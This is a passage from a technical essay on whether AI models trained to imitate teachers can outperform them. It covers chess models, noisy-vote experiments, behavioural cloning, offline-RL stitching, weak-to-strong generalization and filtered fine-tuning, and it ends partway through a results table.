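Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed to improve on its teachers because their moves were less diverse. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, they found that players' choices were spread less evenly over the legal moves as the rating limit rose. In their interpretation, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The 1500-rated player still lacks skills that can't be gained from a vote among similar players.

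This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The measurement covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. It also counts variety among good moves, not just among mistakes. All three models were the same size and played without seeing the board, and a rating of about 1500 may be the best a model of that size can reach when it plays this way. That would also explain why two models with different teachers reached about the same rating. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

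The Maia chess models, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020, are a second example. Some of the rated bots that Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate Stockfish were Maia models. Each model was trained to predict the moves of players in a narrow band of ratings, not to win. Maia's developers note that the models play better than the players they learned from, because they make the typical player's move every time. A real player at that level usually makes the typical move but occasionally makes a much worse one.

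Zhang and colleagues tried two other settings. In a simulation, five artificial experts sorted data into ten categories, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A student trained on their combined labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. They also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. This shows that lowering the temperature can help outside chess, but it doesn't show transcendence, since nobody measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have answered.

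They write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not have devised. The chess results are consistent with that, because a rating of 1500 is well within the range of ordinary human players. But the results do count against the idea that a model trained to imitate people is limited to the level of the best person in its data. Cohen's suggested exemption for models that imitate people rested on roughly this limit. A fixed human ceiling is easier to defend if it refers to what people can do in general.

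### When most of the answers are wrong

The vote can succeed even when every demonstrator is usually wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, as one of three ways a student can beat its teachers. The other two involve using specialists' knowledge and combining it. They replaced the names in a real database of facts with fictional ones, so that the model couldn't know any of the facts from pretraining. They then simulated experts who, for each fact, believed either the true version or a false one that substituted something of the same type, such as one country for another.

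Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million short paragraphs in which the experts wrote what they believed. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always took its top choice. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

The vote is more reliable with many experts than with few. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer and the other 80 are divided among many false ones, so the truth usually wins. With only five experts, there would often be no winner. If no two experts ever made the same mistake, the truth would win outright whenever at least two of the five knew it, which would happen 26% of the time. When only one knew it, a random choice among the five different answers would sometimes be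 right, raising the vote's overall success rate to about 34%.

Image classifiers can learn from even worse data. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. If the random labels were spread evenly over the ten digits, each image had the right label about 11% of the time and each wrong label a little under 10% of the time. With enough examples, that small difference was enough for the networks to learn the right label.

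In both experiments, the researchers generated the errors at random, so they could cancel out over a large number of answers. Real demonstrators' errors are unlikely to be so random. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions about a subject. If a hundred programmers all misread the same ambiguous documentation in the same way, their most common answer would be wrong.

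### Earlier versions of the same effect

Psychologists have found that a simple model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed data from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the same 11 scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

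In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula agreed with the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. These formulas were tested on the same patients they were fitted to. When Goldberg instead fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists did in 72% of the comparisons.

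A person may rate the same set of scores differently on a bad day, but a formula always gives the same rating. It also predicts a single average number instead of a range of possible answers, so it needs no temperature setting. Goldberg wrote the formula's advantage over the psychologist as

advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₛ is how well a linear formula can predict the psychologist's ratings.
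- Rₑ is how well a linear formula can predict the actual diagnoses.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
- C measures how far the psychologist's departures from the formula contain real insight about the patients.

The first term is the gain from removing inconsistency, and the second is the loss from discarding insight that a linear formula can't capture. With Goldberg's average figures for the individual psychologists, the terms are about 0.072 and 0.046, so the net gain is roughly 0.03.

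He repeated the calculation after averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. These averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula. Fitting a formula to them lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency and made the ratings much more predictable, so the benefit of removing the rest fell to about 0.036, while losing insight lowered the correlation by about 0.052.

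One formula also beat every psychologist, scoring 0.43 against 0.39 for the best of them, although the person it imitated had scored only 0.36. But nobody could have identified it as the best formula without knowing the diagnoses.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes questioned whether removing inconsistency was the explanation. In all five comparisons he reviewed, including Goldberg's, the models of the judges beat the judges on average. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then tried formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each score should count for or against. These did about as well as the models of the judges. In one study, where the task was to predict students' grades, the judges averaged a correlation of 0.33, their models 0.50 and the random formulas 0.51. Giving every score equal weight produced 0.60.

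If random weights work as well as the judge's own, then little of the models' success can come from a good strategy that the judge applied inconsistently. Adding up a few relevant scores is an effective way to make these predictions, and the judges did it badly. A student can therefore beat its teacher because its structure suits the task, and averaging out errors may not be the reason. This objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues' models, because the same trained network, with the same structure, beat its teachers at low temperature but not at a temperature of 1.

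The only published exception Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers predicting which firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models that imitated them classified 72% correctly. Robert Libby, who ran the study, thought this might be because the officers were highly skilled and the outcome was easy to measure. Goldberg disputed the result. After he rescaled the financial data, most of the models beat their officers.

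Engineers found a similar effect when they began turning recordings of skilled operators into control programs, a method known as behavioural cloning. According to Sammut's review *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (1996), Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie first demonstrated the method in 1990, on the task of balancing a pole. They observed what became known as the "clean-up effect", which Bratko (1997) defines as a clone surpassing its original.

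In *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992), three people each flew a simulator 30 times, following a fixed plan from take-off to landing. The flights produced about 90,000 recorded control actions. A computer program turned each pilot's records into decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules for operating the controls. The researchers then removed branches until the resulting autopilot could no longer fly, and kept the smallest version that still could.

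The resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. According to Sammut, the pilots' records contained many unnecessary actions, some from inconsistency and some to correct for moments of inattention, and removing branches got rid of them. The researchers trained a separate autopilot for each pilot, so each student averaged one person's behaviour over time, not several people's opinions. In a later study by Urbančič and Bratko, programs that imitated the operators of a simulated container crane also outperformed their trainers.

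But the flight and crane programs failed easily when the starting conditions changed or something disturbed them. A pilot flying level in still air has little to do, so the recordings contained few examples of getting back on course. Arentz later produced a more robust autopilot by adding random disturbances to the simulator while the human pilots were flying. Without examples of recovery, a copy can outperform its teacher on a routine task but do worse when something goes wrong.

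### Averaging over a long task

Mistakes compound over a long task, so an agent could gain more from averaging than a classifier does. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step the demonstrators choose the right action 60% of the time and make varied mistakes otherwise. If a single mistake fails the task, a demonstrator completes it with probability 0.6²⁰, or about once in 27,000 attempts. A student that always takes the most common action completes it every time. As in the earlier 100-step example, a pass@k test would make this look like a new capability, although the student would only be doing what its teachers usually do at each step.

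A real student is unlikely to gain this much. The theory assumes that several demonstrators respond to each situation, but Zhang and colleagues point out that after about 15 moves most chess games are in a position that appears in no other game in the data. To average out errors there, the student has to recognise that different positions call for similar moves. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that ChessFormer does this, since its internal representations of positions reflect which side is winning. A coding agent's history is longer and more varied than a chess game, with different file names, error messages and earlier attempts, so the student has to generalise further to find anything to average.

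Votes are also harder to count when actions are written as text. Language models choose one token at a time, which for ChessFormer is a single character, so the most popular first character may not belong to the most popular move. Suppose 40% of players move a pawn to e4, 30% move a knight to one square, and 30% move a knight to another. Knight moves are written starting with N, so 60% of the moves start with N, and a model that always picks the most likely next character will move a knight rather than play e4. An agent has even more ways to express the same decision. For example, it might undo a change with one of several commands or by editing the file, which splits the vote for undoing it.

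Low temperature also reduces coverage. An agent that always takes its top choice will tend to repeat the same attempt, so it gains little from more tries. If the right approach to a bug was the teachers' second most common one, an exact copy of the teachers will find it occasionally, but a student at near-zero temperature may never find it. Yue and colleagues observed a similar trade-off between reliability and coverage in RL.

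### When the teacher is already reliable

Imitating people and then lowering the student's temperature can produce something new, because people have no temperature setting to lower. With an AI teacher, the developer can lower the teacher's temperature directly. In Zhang and colleagues' idealised setting, a student trained on a single AI agent's trajectories learns that agent's probabilities, so lowering the student's temperature gives the same result as lowering the teacher's. The student may beat the teacher at the temperature used to record the trajectories, but it won't beat the teacher run at its best temperature.

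A real student could still have an advantage, because lowering the temperature doesn't remove every kind of inconsistency. An agent might always fix a bug when the file has one name and always fail when it has another. A student that ignored the name could average over both cases, much as Goldberg's formulas averaged over a psychologist's good and bad days. But the student would have to ignore irrelevant details without also ignoring relevant ones.

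A student also has less noise to average out when it imitates the most capable agents, because RL has usually made their behaviour more consistent already. Their remaining errors are more likely to be ones they make repeatedly, and imitation reproduces those.

A developer could combine several strong agents from different companies, which would help if they failed in different ways, but there is some evidence that language models often fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. These were mostly tests of short answers, and agents may differ more over a long task. Still, strong models with similar errors are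 the opposite of the hundred weak experts in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, who shared almost no mistakes.

Suppose the best existing agent fixes 90 of 100 bugs on average with one attempt per bug. It fixes 85 every time, fixes ten half the time, and never fixes the other five because it always makes the same wrong assumption. Averaging can raise its score to 95 at most, and only if the agent's usual choice at each step on the ten uncertain bugs is right. If its usual choice is wrong on more than half of those ten, averaging will lower the score. Fixing the remaining five requires knowledge that is missing from the agent's trajectories.

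## How a student can add other teachers' knowledge or its own

Knowledge missing from one agent's trajectories may be present in another agent's, or already in the student. Abreu and colleagues describe two ways a student can benefit from several teachers. In skill selection, at least one teacher can do the task, and the student learns to follow that teacher on it. In skill generalisation, no teacher can do the task, and the student has to combine what several of them know.

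### Following the right teacher

Zhang and colleagues proved that a student that copies its teachers exactly matches their average performance, but they assumed that every teacher responds to each kind of situation equally often. Skill selection drops this assumption. Suppose agent A fixes 80% of database bugs and 20% of web bugs, agent B does the reverse, and a test contains equal numbers of both, so each agent scores 50%. If A supplies 90% of the database trajectories and B supplies 90% of the web trajectories, a student that copies them exactly will fix 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of each kind of bug. It beats both teachers at a temperature of 1, without averaging out any errors. If the shares were reversed, so that each agent mostly supplied trajectories for the bugs it is worse at fixing, the student would fix only 26%.

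For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student copying the mixture can beat both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here rₐ(x) is expert a's expected reward on input x, g(a|x) is the probability that a training example with that input came from a, and E is the average over the test inputs. In words, the expert who does better on an input must also tend to supply more of the examples of it. The proof starts from the student's gain on input x, which is g(b|x)·(r_b(x) − rₐ(x)) over a and g(a|x)·(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) over b. If the student beats both experts, each gain is positive on average, so the average of their sum, which is the expression above, is also positive.

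Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. If A fixes 90% of all bugs, B fixes 50%, and A supplies 60% of the trajectories, the expression is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is positive. But the student fixes only 74% of bugs, far fewer than A.

To test this on a language model, Abreu and colleagues returned to their database of fictional facts and divided it into 5,000 clusters, each representing an area of expertise. Each simulated expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts, depending on the experiment. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how closely the experts kept to their own subjects. At 0.8, an expert wrote down every fact in a cluster it knew completely and a fifth of the facts in a cluster it knew nothing about. With enough experts, the student completed the facts almost perfectly, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. The experiment was meant to cover shared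 misconceptions, but the simulated experts again made their mistakes independently, so averaging out errors may explain part of the result.

People tend to write about subjects they know, which helps to meet the condition. With AI teachers, a developer can meet it by testing several agents and recording each one on the tasks it does best. The student in the bug example is broader than either teacher, though it still falls short of A on database bugs and of B on web bugs. But if a job involves one bug of each kind and the two repairs are independent, each teacher completes the job with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the student with probability 0.74², or about 55%.

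### Questions that no teacher could answer

That student had examples of both kinds of repair. Abreu and colleagues also tested a harder case, in which the student has to connect facts from different experts. For example, naming the award that a film's screenwriter won requires knowing who wrote the film and what that person won. Each expert held a single cluster of facts, so for many of these "two-hop" questions the two facts were split between experts and no expert could answer.

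They trained a model with about a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 two-hop statements that some expert could have made alone. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so it usually had both facts it needed but failed to combine them. Rephrasing the single facts in several ways raised its accuracy to 37%, while rephrasing the two-hop statements made no difference.

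They argue that a model might connect facts because doing so takes less memory. Memorising every two-hop statement takes one entry per statement, whereas combining facts takes one entry per fact, plus a fixed amount for the combining. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should switch to combining once the two-hop statements outnumber the facts by more than that fixed amount. The experiment used 80,000 statements and about 54,500 facts, so either the fixed amount is large or the preference for simple solutions is weaker than the argument assumes.

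When the model could first write down the intermediate answer, such as the screenwriter's name, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. The result is encouraging for imitation of agents, and the 60% is more relevant to them than the 34%, because agents normally write out their reasoning and can look up an intermediate result with a tool.

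### An agent with two teachers

*Agentic-R1* (Du, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined two AI teachers with different strengths. OpenHands, a tool-using agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved mathematics problems by writing and running code, while DeepSeek-R1 reasoned in text. The student was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

For each training problem, one of the two teachers, chosen at random, wrote a solution. The other teacher saw that solution and wrote its own, and a program graded both. If the second solution was right, the training example contained both, with a sentence about changing the approach between them if the first was wrong. If only the first was right, the example contained only the first. If both were wrong, the problem was discarded. This produced about 2,600 examples.

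On 300 combinatorics problems with large numerical answers, the student's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 50.9%, while the tool-using teacher scored 48.4%. The main results in the same paper give 44.5% before training and 49.4% after. The student started less than four percentage points behind that teacher and finished one to two and a half points ahead, a lead of three to eight problems. This comparison doesn't include the other teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it doesn't show that the student beat the better of the two.

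The student mainly learned when to use a tool. It ran code on 79.2% of the combinatorics problems but on only 52.0% of the problems from the AMC, an easier school competition, where its score fell slightly from 84.8% to 82.2%. This difference in tool use fits skill selection, since the student already knew how to reason in text and had seen plenty of code, and the examples taught it which approach suited which problem. Du and colleagues say that 2,600 examples would probably be too few to teach a new way of reasoning.

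Joining the solutions mattered a great deal. When each training example came from only one teacher, the student scored 50.8% on the AMC problems, far below its starting score. Mixing examples from two good teachers without showing the student how to move between their approaches made it worse. The grader also decided which solutions the student saw, a step that plain imitation leaves out.

### Joining the good parts of different attempts

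Du and colleagues joined whole solutions by a fixed rule. An agent would gain more if it could join parts of trajectories itself. Suppose a developer has two trajectories for the bug with the missing library function. In one, the agent finds the missing function quickly but makes the sweeping change and gives up. In the other, it follows false leads for an hour before finding the missing function, then writes the wrapper that passes all the tests. The ideal trajectory would combine the quick search from the first with the wrapper from the second.

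RL researchers call this stitching. They study it mostly in offline RL, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and their rewards without making new attempts. Many such methods estimate a value for each state:

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ·V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (This version leaves out chance.) In the example, the wrapper earns a reward, so the state "missing function found" gets a high value. The quick diagnosis leads to that state, so it gets a high value too, even though the trajectory it came from failed. The program then chooses the quick diagnosis followed by the wrapper, a combination that nobody demonstrated.

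Imitation has no such values to pass backwards. If the student treats both moments after the diagnosis as the same situation, it copies each continuation half the time and produces the ideal trajectory by chance in a quarter of its attempts. A language model may not even do that, because it sees the whole history and can learn to continue each of the two histories the way the original agent did.

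One attempted solution is to label each trajectory with its outcome and then ask the student for a success. The best-known model of this kind is the Decision Transformer. In the example, the quick diagnosis appears only in a failed trajectory, so a student asked for success will copy the slow start. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a general problem. The student has to handle combinations of a starting point and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory, and collecting more trajectories from the same demonstrators may not supply them. Two methods of this type failed on datasets that excluded such combinations, even with abundant data. The training data in the usual benchmarks for stitching contained combinations that were supposed to be new, which may be why some earlier studies reported success.

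Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared imitation with offline RL more broadly. They bound how far a cloned policy can fall short of the best possible one by roughly

(C* − 1)·H / 2 + S·H / N

H is the length of the task, S is the number of possible states and N is the amount of data. C* measures how poorly the recorded actions cover what the best policy would do, and it equals 1 when the data come from that policy. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so a student of imperfect teachers may stay imperfect however much data it gets. Under suitable conditions, the shortfall of offline RL grows only with the square root of H, even when it learns from noisier data. Cloning only the most successful trajectories can reduce C*, but the bound for this method still grows in proportion to H.

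On three simulated robot-arm tasks, cloning an expert succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time. Offline RL trained on the same amount of noisy data, including failed attempts, succeeded 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. These gains needn't all come from stitching, since failed attempts also show what to avoid. But when both methods learned from an expert in a large maze, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and offline RL never did.

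Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Ghugare and colleagues improved stitching without using rewards. When a trajectory passes close to a state in another trajectory, they relabel it with a goal that the other one later reached. This improved success rates by up to 2.5 times, but it requires a way to measure how close two states are. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that two families of RL methods could both stitch, though only one was expected to, and that the size of the neural network mattered much more than the choice between them. Larger networks might help imitation too, but the study didn't test that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, still calls stitching the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

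These experiments used mazes, robots and games, where it is fairly easy to tell when two trajectories have reached the same state. This is harder for a coding agent, because two histories with different file edits may or may not be equivalent, but a language model can make that judgement. *SE-Agent* (2025) prompts a model to compare two agent trajectories, list their strengths and write a new trajectory that combines them. A developer could run the merged plan, check that it works, and use the resulting trajectory as a demonstration. The student would then imitate something none of the original agents did, but the improvement would come from the merging and checking done before imitation began.

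### A student that knows more than its teacher

The student may also bring knowledge of its own. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their concern was how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure was

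performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

The larger models usually did better than the models that had labelled their data. They recovered a good part of the gap on language tasks, especially when an extra term in the loss favoured the student's own confident answers over the teacher's labels. They recovered much less at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues argued that the larger model already had the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that the weak labels mostly specified the task. On this explanation, imitation draws out knowledge the model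 already has, as Yue and colleagues' results suggest RL does.

Microsoft made an early claim of this kind about a finished model, phi-4, a small model from December 2024. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of phi-4's training text and reported that phi-4 outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions. Phi-4 was worse than GPT-4o at recalling facts. Its training also included real text and a stage that taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones, so imitation was only part of the method.

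### Weak teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested weak teachers during pretraining itself. They trained 24 teachers, with between 0.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens of educational web text. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Its loss combined two goals:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss on the real text) + α · (loss on matching the teacher's probabilities)

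At α = 0 this is ordinary pretraining, and at α = 1 the student only imitates. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best. The table shows the effect on the student's average accuracy over 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. Changes are relative to the 40.1% the student scored without a teacher, so a change of 1% is about 0.4 percentage points.

| Teacher's size and training | Teacher's own score | Change with the best mix | Change with imitation only |
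|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 37.8% | +1.3% | −4.5% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 39.9% | +1.5% | −0.9% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 43.2% | +4.3% | +3.6% |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | 42.7% | +4.3% | +1.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 46.6% | +2.8% | +1.2% |

The first teacher was smaller than the student and had seen less text, but it still helped when the student put 80% of the weight on real text. When the student imitated the teacher alone, it got worse. The student was already the better model before the teacher contributed anything, so the result shows that a weak teacher can usefully supplement real data, not that a student can learn to beat a weak teacher by copying it.

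The gain is also small. The 1.3% improvement is about half a percentage point, less than the 0.7-point gap between two larger models that differed only in their random seeds (42.2% and 42.9%). Lu and Liu removed some of this noise by giving the student and its baseline the same seed and data order, but choosing the best of six values of α will have slightly favoured the teachers.

The strongest teacher, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, helped the student less than the same model had after 30 billion tokens, although the extra training had raised its own score by almost four points. The student did best with a teacher of its own size with more training and with the large teacher with little training. Lu and Liu attribute this to compatibility, meaning that a small student learns less from the probabilities of a model much larger and more heavily trained than itself.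 With either of the best two teachers, the student scored about 42%, still below its teacher.

The second row of the table is a case of self-distillation. The teacher and student had the same size and amount of training and differed only in their random seeds, yet the student ended up slightly better than both its teacher and its own baseline. The effect also appeared at the other sizes and was largest, at 3.1%, when one 8-billion-parameter model taught another. *Born-Again Neural Networks*, a 2018 study of image classifiers, had found the same thing. One likely reason is that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than the single word that came next in the text.

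Weak teachers were less useful to larger students. When teacher and student were each trained on 50 billion tokens, a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher improved a 1.7-billion-parameter student by 0.7% and a 3.8-billion-parameter student by 0.3%, but made an 8-billion-parameter student 0.3% worse. All these models are tiny by current standards, and none of the students came near the frontier. Improving on a student's own baseline is also a much easier test than beating the best existing system.

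### Learning from a weaker model's mistakes

A weak model can also serve as an example of what a stronger one should not do. In *LightReasoner*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters work through school problems, and compared its next-token probabilities with those of a general model a third of its size. They kept only the steps where the probabilities differed strongly, and trained the larger model to favour the tokens with the highest ratio of its own probability to the smaller model's. If the larger model gives two options 70% and 30%, and the smaller one gives them 20% and 60%, the ratios are 3.5 and 0.5. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a new target of 87.5% and 12.5%.

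The method raised the larger model's average over seven benchmarks from 42.4% to 54.2% without any labels showing which answers were correct. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions gave 50.1%. But when Wang and colleagues applied the method to the developer's instruction-tuned version, the average barely changed, from 67.7% to 67.8%, and a larger tuned model fell from 73.2% to 72.7%. The method seems to bring out ability that a base model has but doesn't use, and ordinary tuning had already brought out most of it.

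The important case for the four-step argument is a developer whose base model is stronger than the one behind the best existing agent. Lu and Liu note that this is common at the frontier, where the best available teacher often belongs to the previous generation. Such a developer could fine-tune its new model on the old agent's trajectories and might get a better agent without running any RL. It would still have to pretrain the stronger base model.

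## How keeping only successful attempts turns imitation into reinforcement learning

Developers who imitate an agent rarely copy everything it did. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes the standard recipe, in which a teacher attempts each task and the developer runs the task's tests on the result, keeping only the attempts that pass. This is rejection sampling, and the fine-tuning that follows uses the same loss as any other imitation. But the teacher usually has no access to the tests that decide whether its repair counts, so it can't reliably tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The developer can, and by choosing which attempts to keep, gives the student information the teacher lacked.

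Checking a result is often easier than producing it. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, 2026) compares several explanations for why RL can do better than fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, and finds the most support for one based on this difference in difficulty.

### One teacher with two strategies

Suppose a teacher uses two strategies equally often to fix bugs. Strategy A, reproducing the bug before editing anything, works in 50% of attempts. Strategy B, editing straight away, works in 10%. Overall, 30% of the teacher's attempts succeed.

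Out of 1,000 attempts, 250 successes come from A and 50 from B. A student that copies those 300 trajectories uses A five times out of six, so its success rate is 5/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10%, or about 43%. If the developer then collects 1,000 attempts from the student and filters again, A's successes outnumber B's by 25 to 1, and the next student's success rate is about 48%. Each round multiplies the ratio of A's successes to B's by five, and the student's success rate approaches 50%, the rate for A alone.

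In general, let R(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ passes and 0 if it fails. The filter turns the teacher's probability q(τ) of producing that trajectory into

q⁺(τ) = q(τ) · R(τ) / P

where P is the teacher's pass rate. If strategy i succeeds with probability sᵢ, a perfect copy of the kept trajectories uses it sᵢ / P times as often as the teacher did. The student's score is then higher than the teacher's by

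gain = (variance of the sᵢ) / (mean of the sᵢ)

counting each strategy as often as the teacher uses it. In the example this is 0.04 / 0.30, or about 13 percentage points. A variance can't be negative, so with a correct test and unlimited data, filtering never hurts, and it helps whenever some strategies work better than others.

This student outperforms its only teacher even when sampled at a temperature of 1, so the improvement doesn't come from majority voting. Filtering can also help when the most common move is a mistake. If chess players make the same blunder half the time, a student that imitates them at low temperature will always make it. Keeping only the games the players won removes many of these blunders from the training data.

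A student trained only on successes still fails half the time, because A working on one bug doesn't guarantee that it will work on the next. On the training bugs, the student could replay what worked. Its gain on new bugs depends on whether the successful attempts share something it can learn, and sometimes they share little. The small model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on its own correct solutions gained less than one percentage point, compared with about twelve from RL.

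### The gradient of filtered imitation

RL adjusts a model's parameters θ to raise its average reward, J(θ). The direction of steepest improvement is the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ)], with τ drawn from the model in training

Filtered SFT raises the average log-probability of the kept trajectories, F(θ), which has the gradient

∇F(θ) = (1/P) · E[R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ)], with τ drawn from whoever made the attempts

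If the model learns from its own attempts, both averages cover the same trajectories when training starts, so ∇F = ∇J / P and both methods update the model in the same direction. DeepSeek's method subtracts the mean reward from every reward, which makes use of the failures and reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

After the first update, the methods diverge. RL makes new attempts with the changed model, while SFT keeps learning from the old ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that filtered SFT maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. They rewrite the average reward in terms of trajectories from the original sampler q, then apply the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x to the ratio p_θ / q:

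J(θ) = E_q[(p_θ(τ) / q(τ)) · R(τ)] ≥ E_q[R(τ) · log p_θ(τ)] + constant

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the quantity that filtered SFT maximises. The bound is exact when the student and the sampler are identical, and it loosens as they diverge. In the two-strategy example, the bound starts at the teacher's 30%. Once the student uses A five times out of six, the student scores 43%, but the bound is only 37%. Using A even more often would raise the real score but lower the bound, because the loss still favours reproducing B's 50 successes. SFT on that batch therefore stops at 43%, and the developer needs new attempts to go further. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) also concludes that, without negative examples, training pushes a model to stay close to whatever generated its data, which limits its progress until it samples again.

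Qin and Springenberg propose tightening the bound by reweighting the examples during training. They report that this method scores 66.7% on AIME 2024 and outperforms ordinary SFT on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found a smaller benefit from their method, which averaged 31.86% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28% for ordinary SFT.

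When a different model, the teacher, made the attempts, the two gradients no longer match at the start of training. The lower bound still holds if the teacher had some chance of producing any attempt the student might make.

### Repeating the filter

The idea of repeating this process is older than language-model agents. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues described expert iteration, which they used to train a program to play the board game Hex. A neural network suggested moves, a search procedure looked ahead from those suggestions to find better ones, and the network learned to imitate the search. The improved network then made the search stronger, which gave the network a better expert to imitate. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop to reach superhuman play at Go without training on human games.

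STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, applied a similar loop to reasoning in text. A language model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, then repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. ReST, which Google researchers published in 2023, scored outputs with a learned reward model and kept those above a threshold that rose between rounds of fine-tuning. Qin and Springenberg interpret the ReST methods as repeatedly optimising their lower bound.

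*Agent Q* (2024) calls this family of methods "reinforced fine-tuning". It describes them as simple and relatively successful, but says they tend to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning.

*CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate a computer, still begins this way. It fine-tunes a model on verified trajectories, collects more, and fine-tunes again. Each round restarts from the same model and adds the new data to the old, which is meant to keep the model from drifting. In the two-strategy example, keeping the old data would slow progress, and the second student would score about 46% instead of 48%. After these rounds, *CUA-Master* switches to RL "to break through the capability plateau".

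### A model that learned from its own filtered work

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tested the filter without a stronger teacher. It used GLM-4.6, an open model from Zhipu AI, as teacher, judge and student. The tasks came from chains of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, where later changes built on or repaired earlier ones. GLM-4.6 worked through each chain, carrying its own code from one stage to the next. As the judge, it scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the human developers' version, and gave feedback for up to three revisions. The researchers discarded trajectories that stayed below 0.8.

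They then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 with and without the filter. The table shows the share of tasks that each version solved.

| Test | Original | After unfiltered attempts | After filtered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
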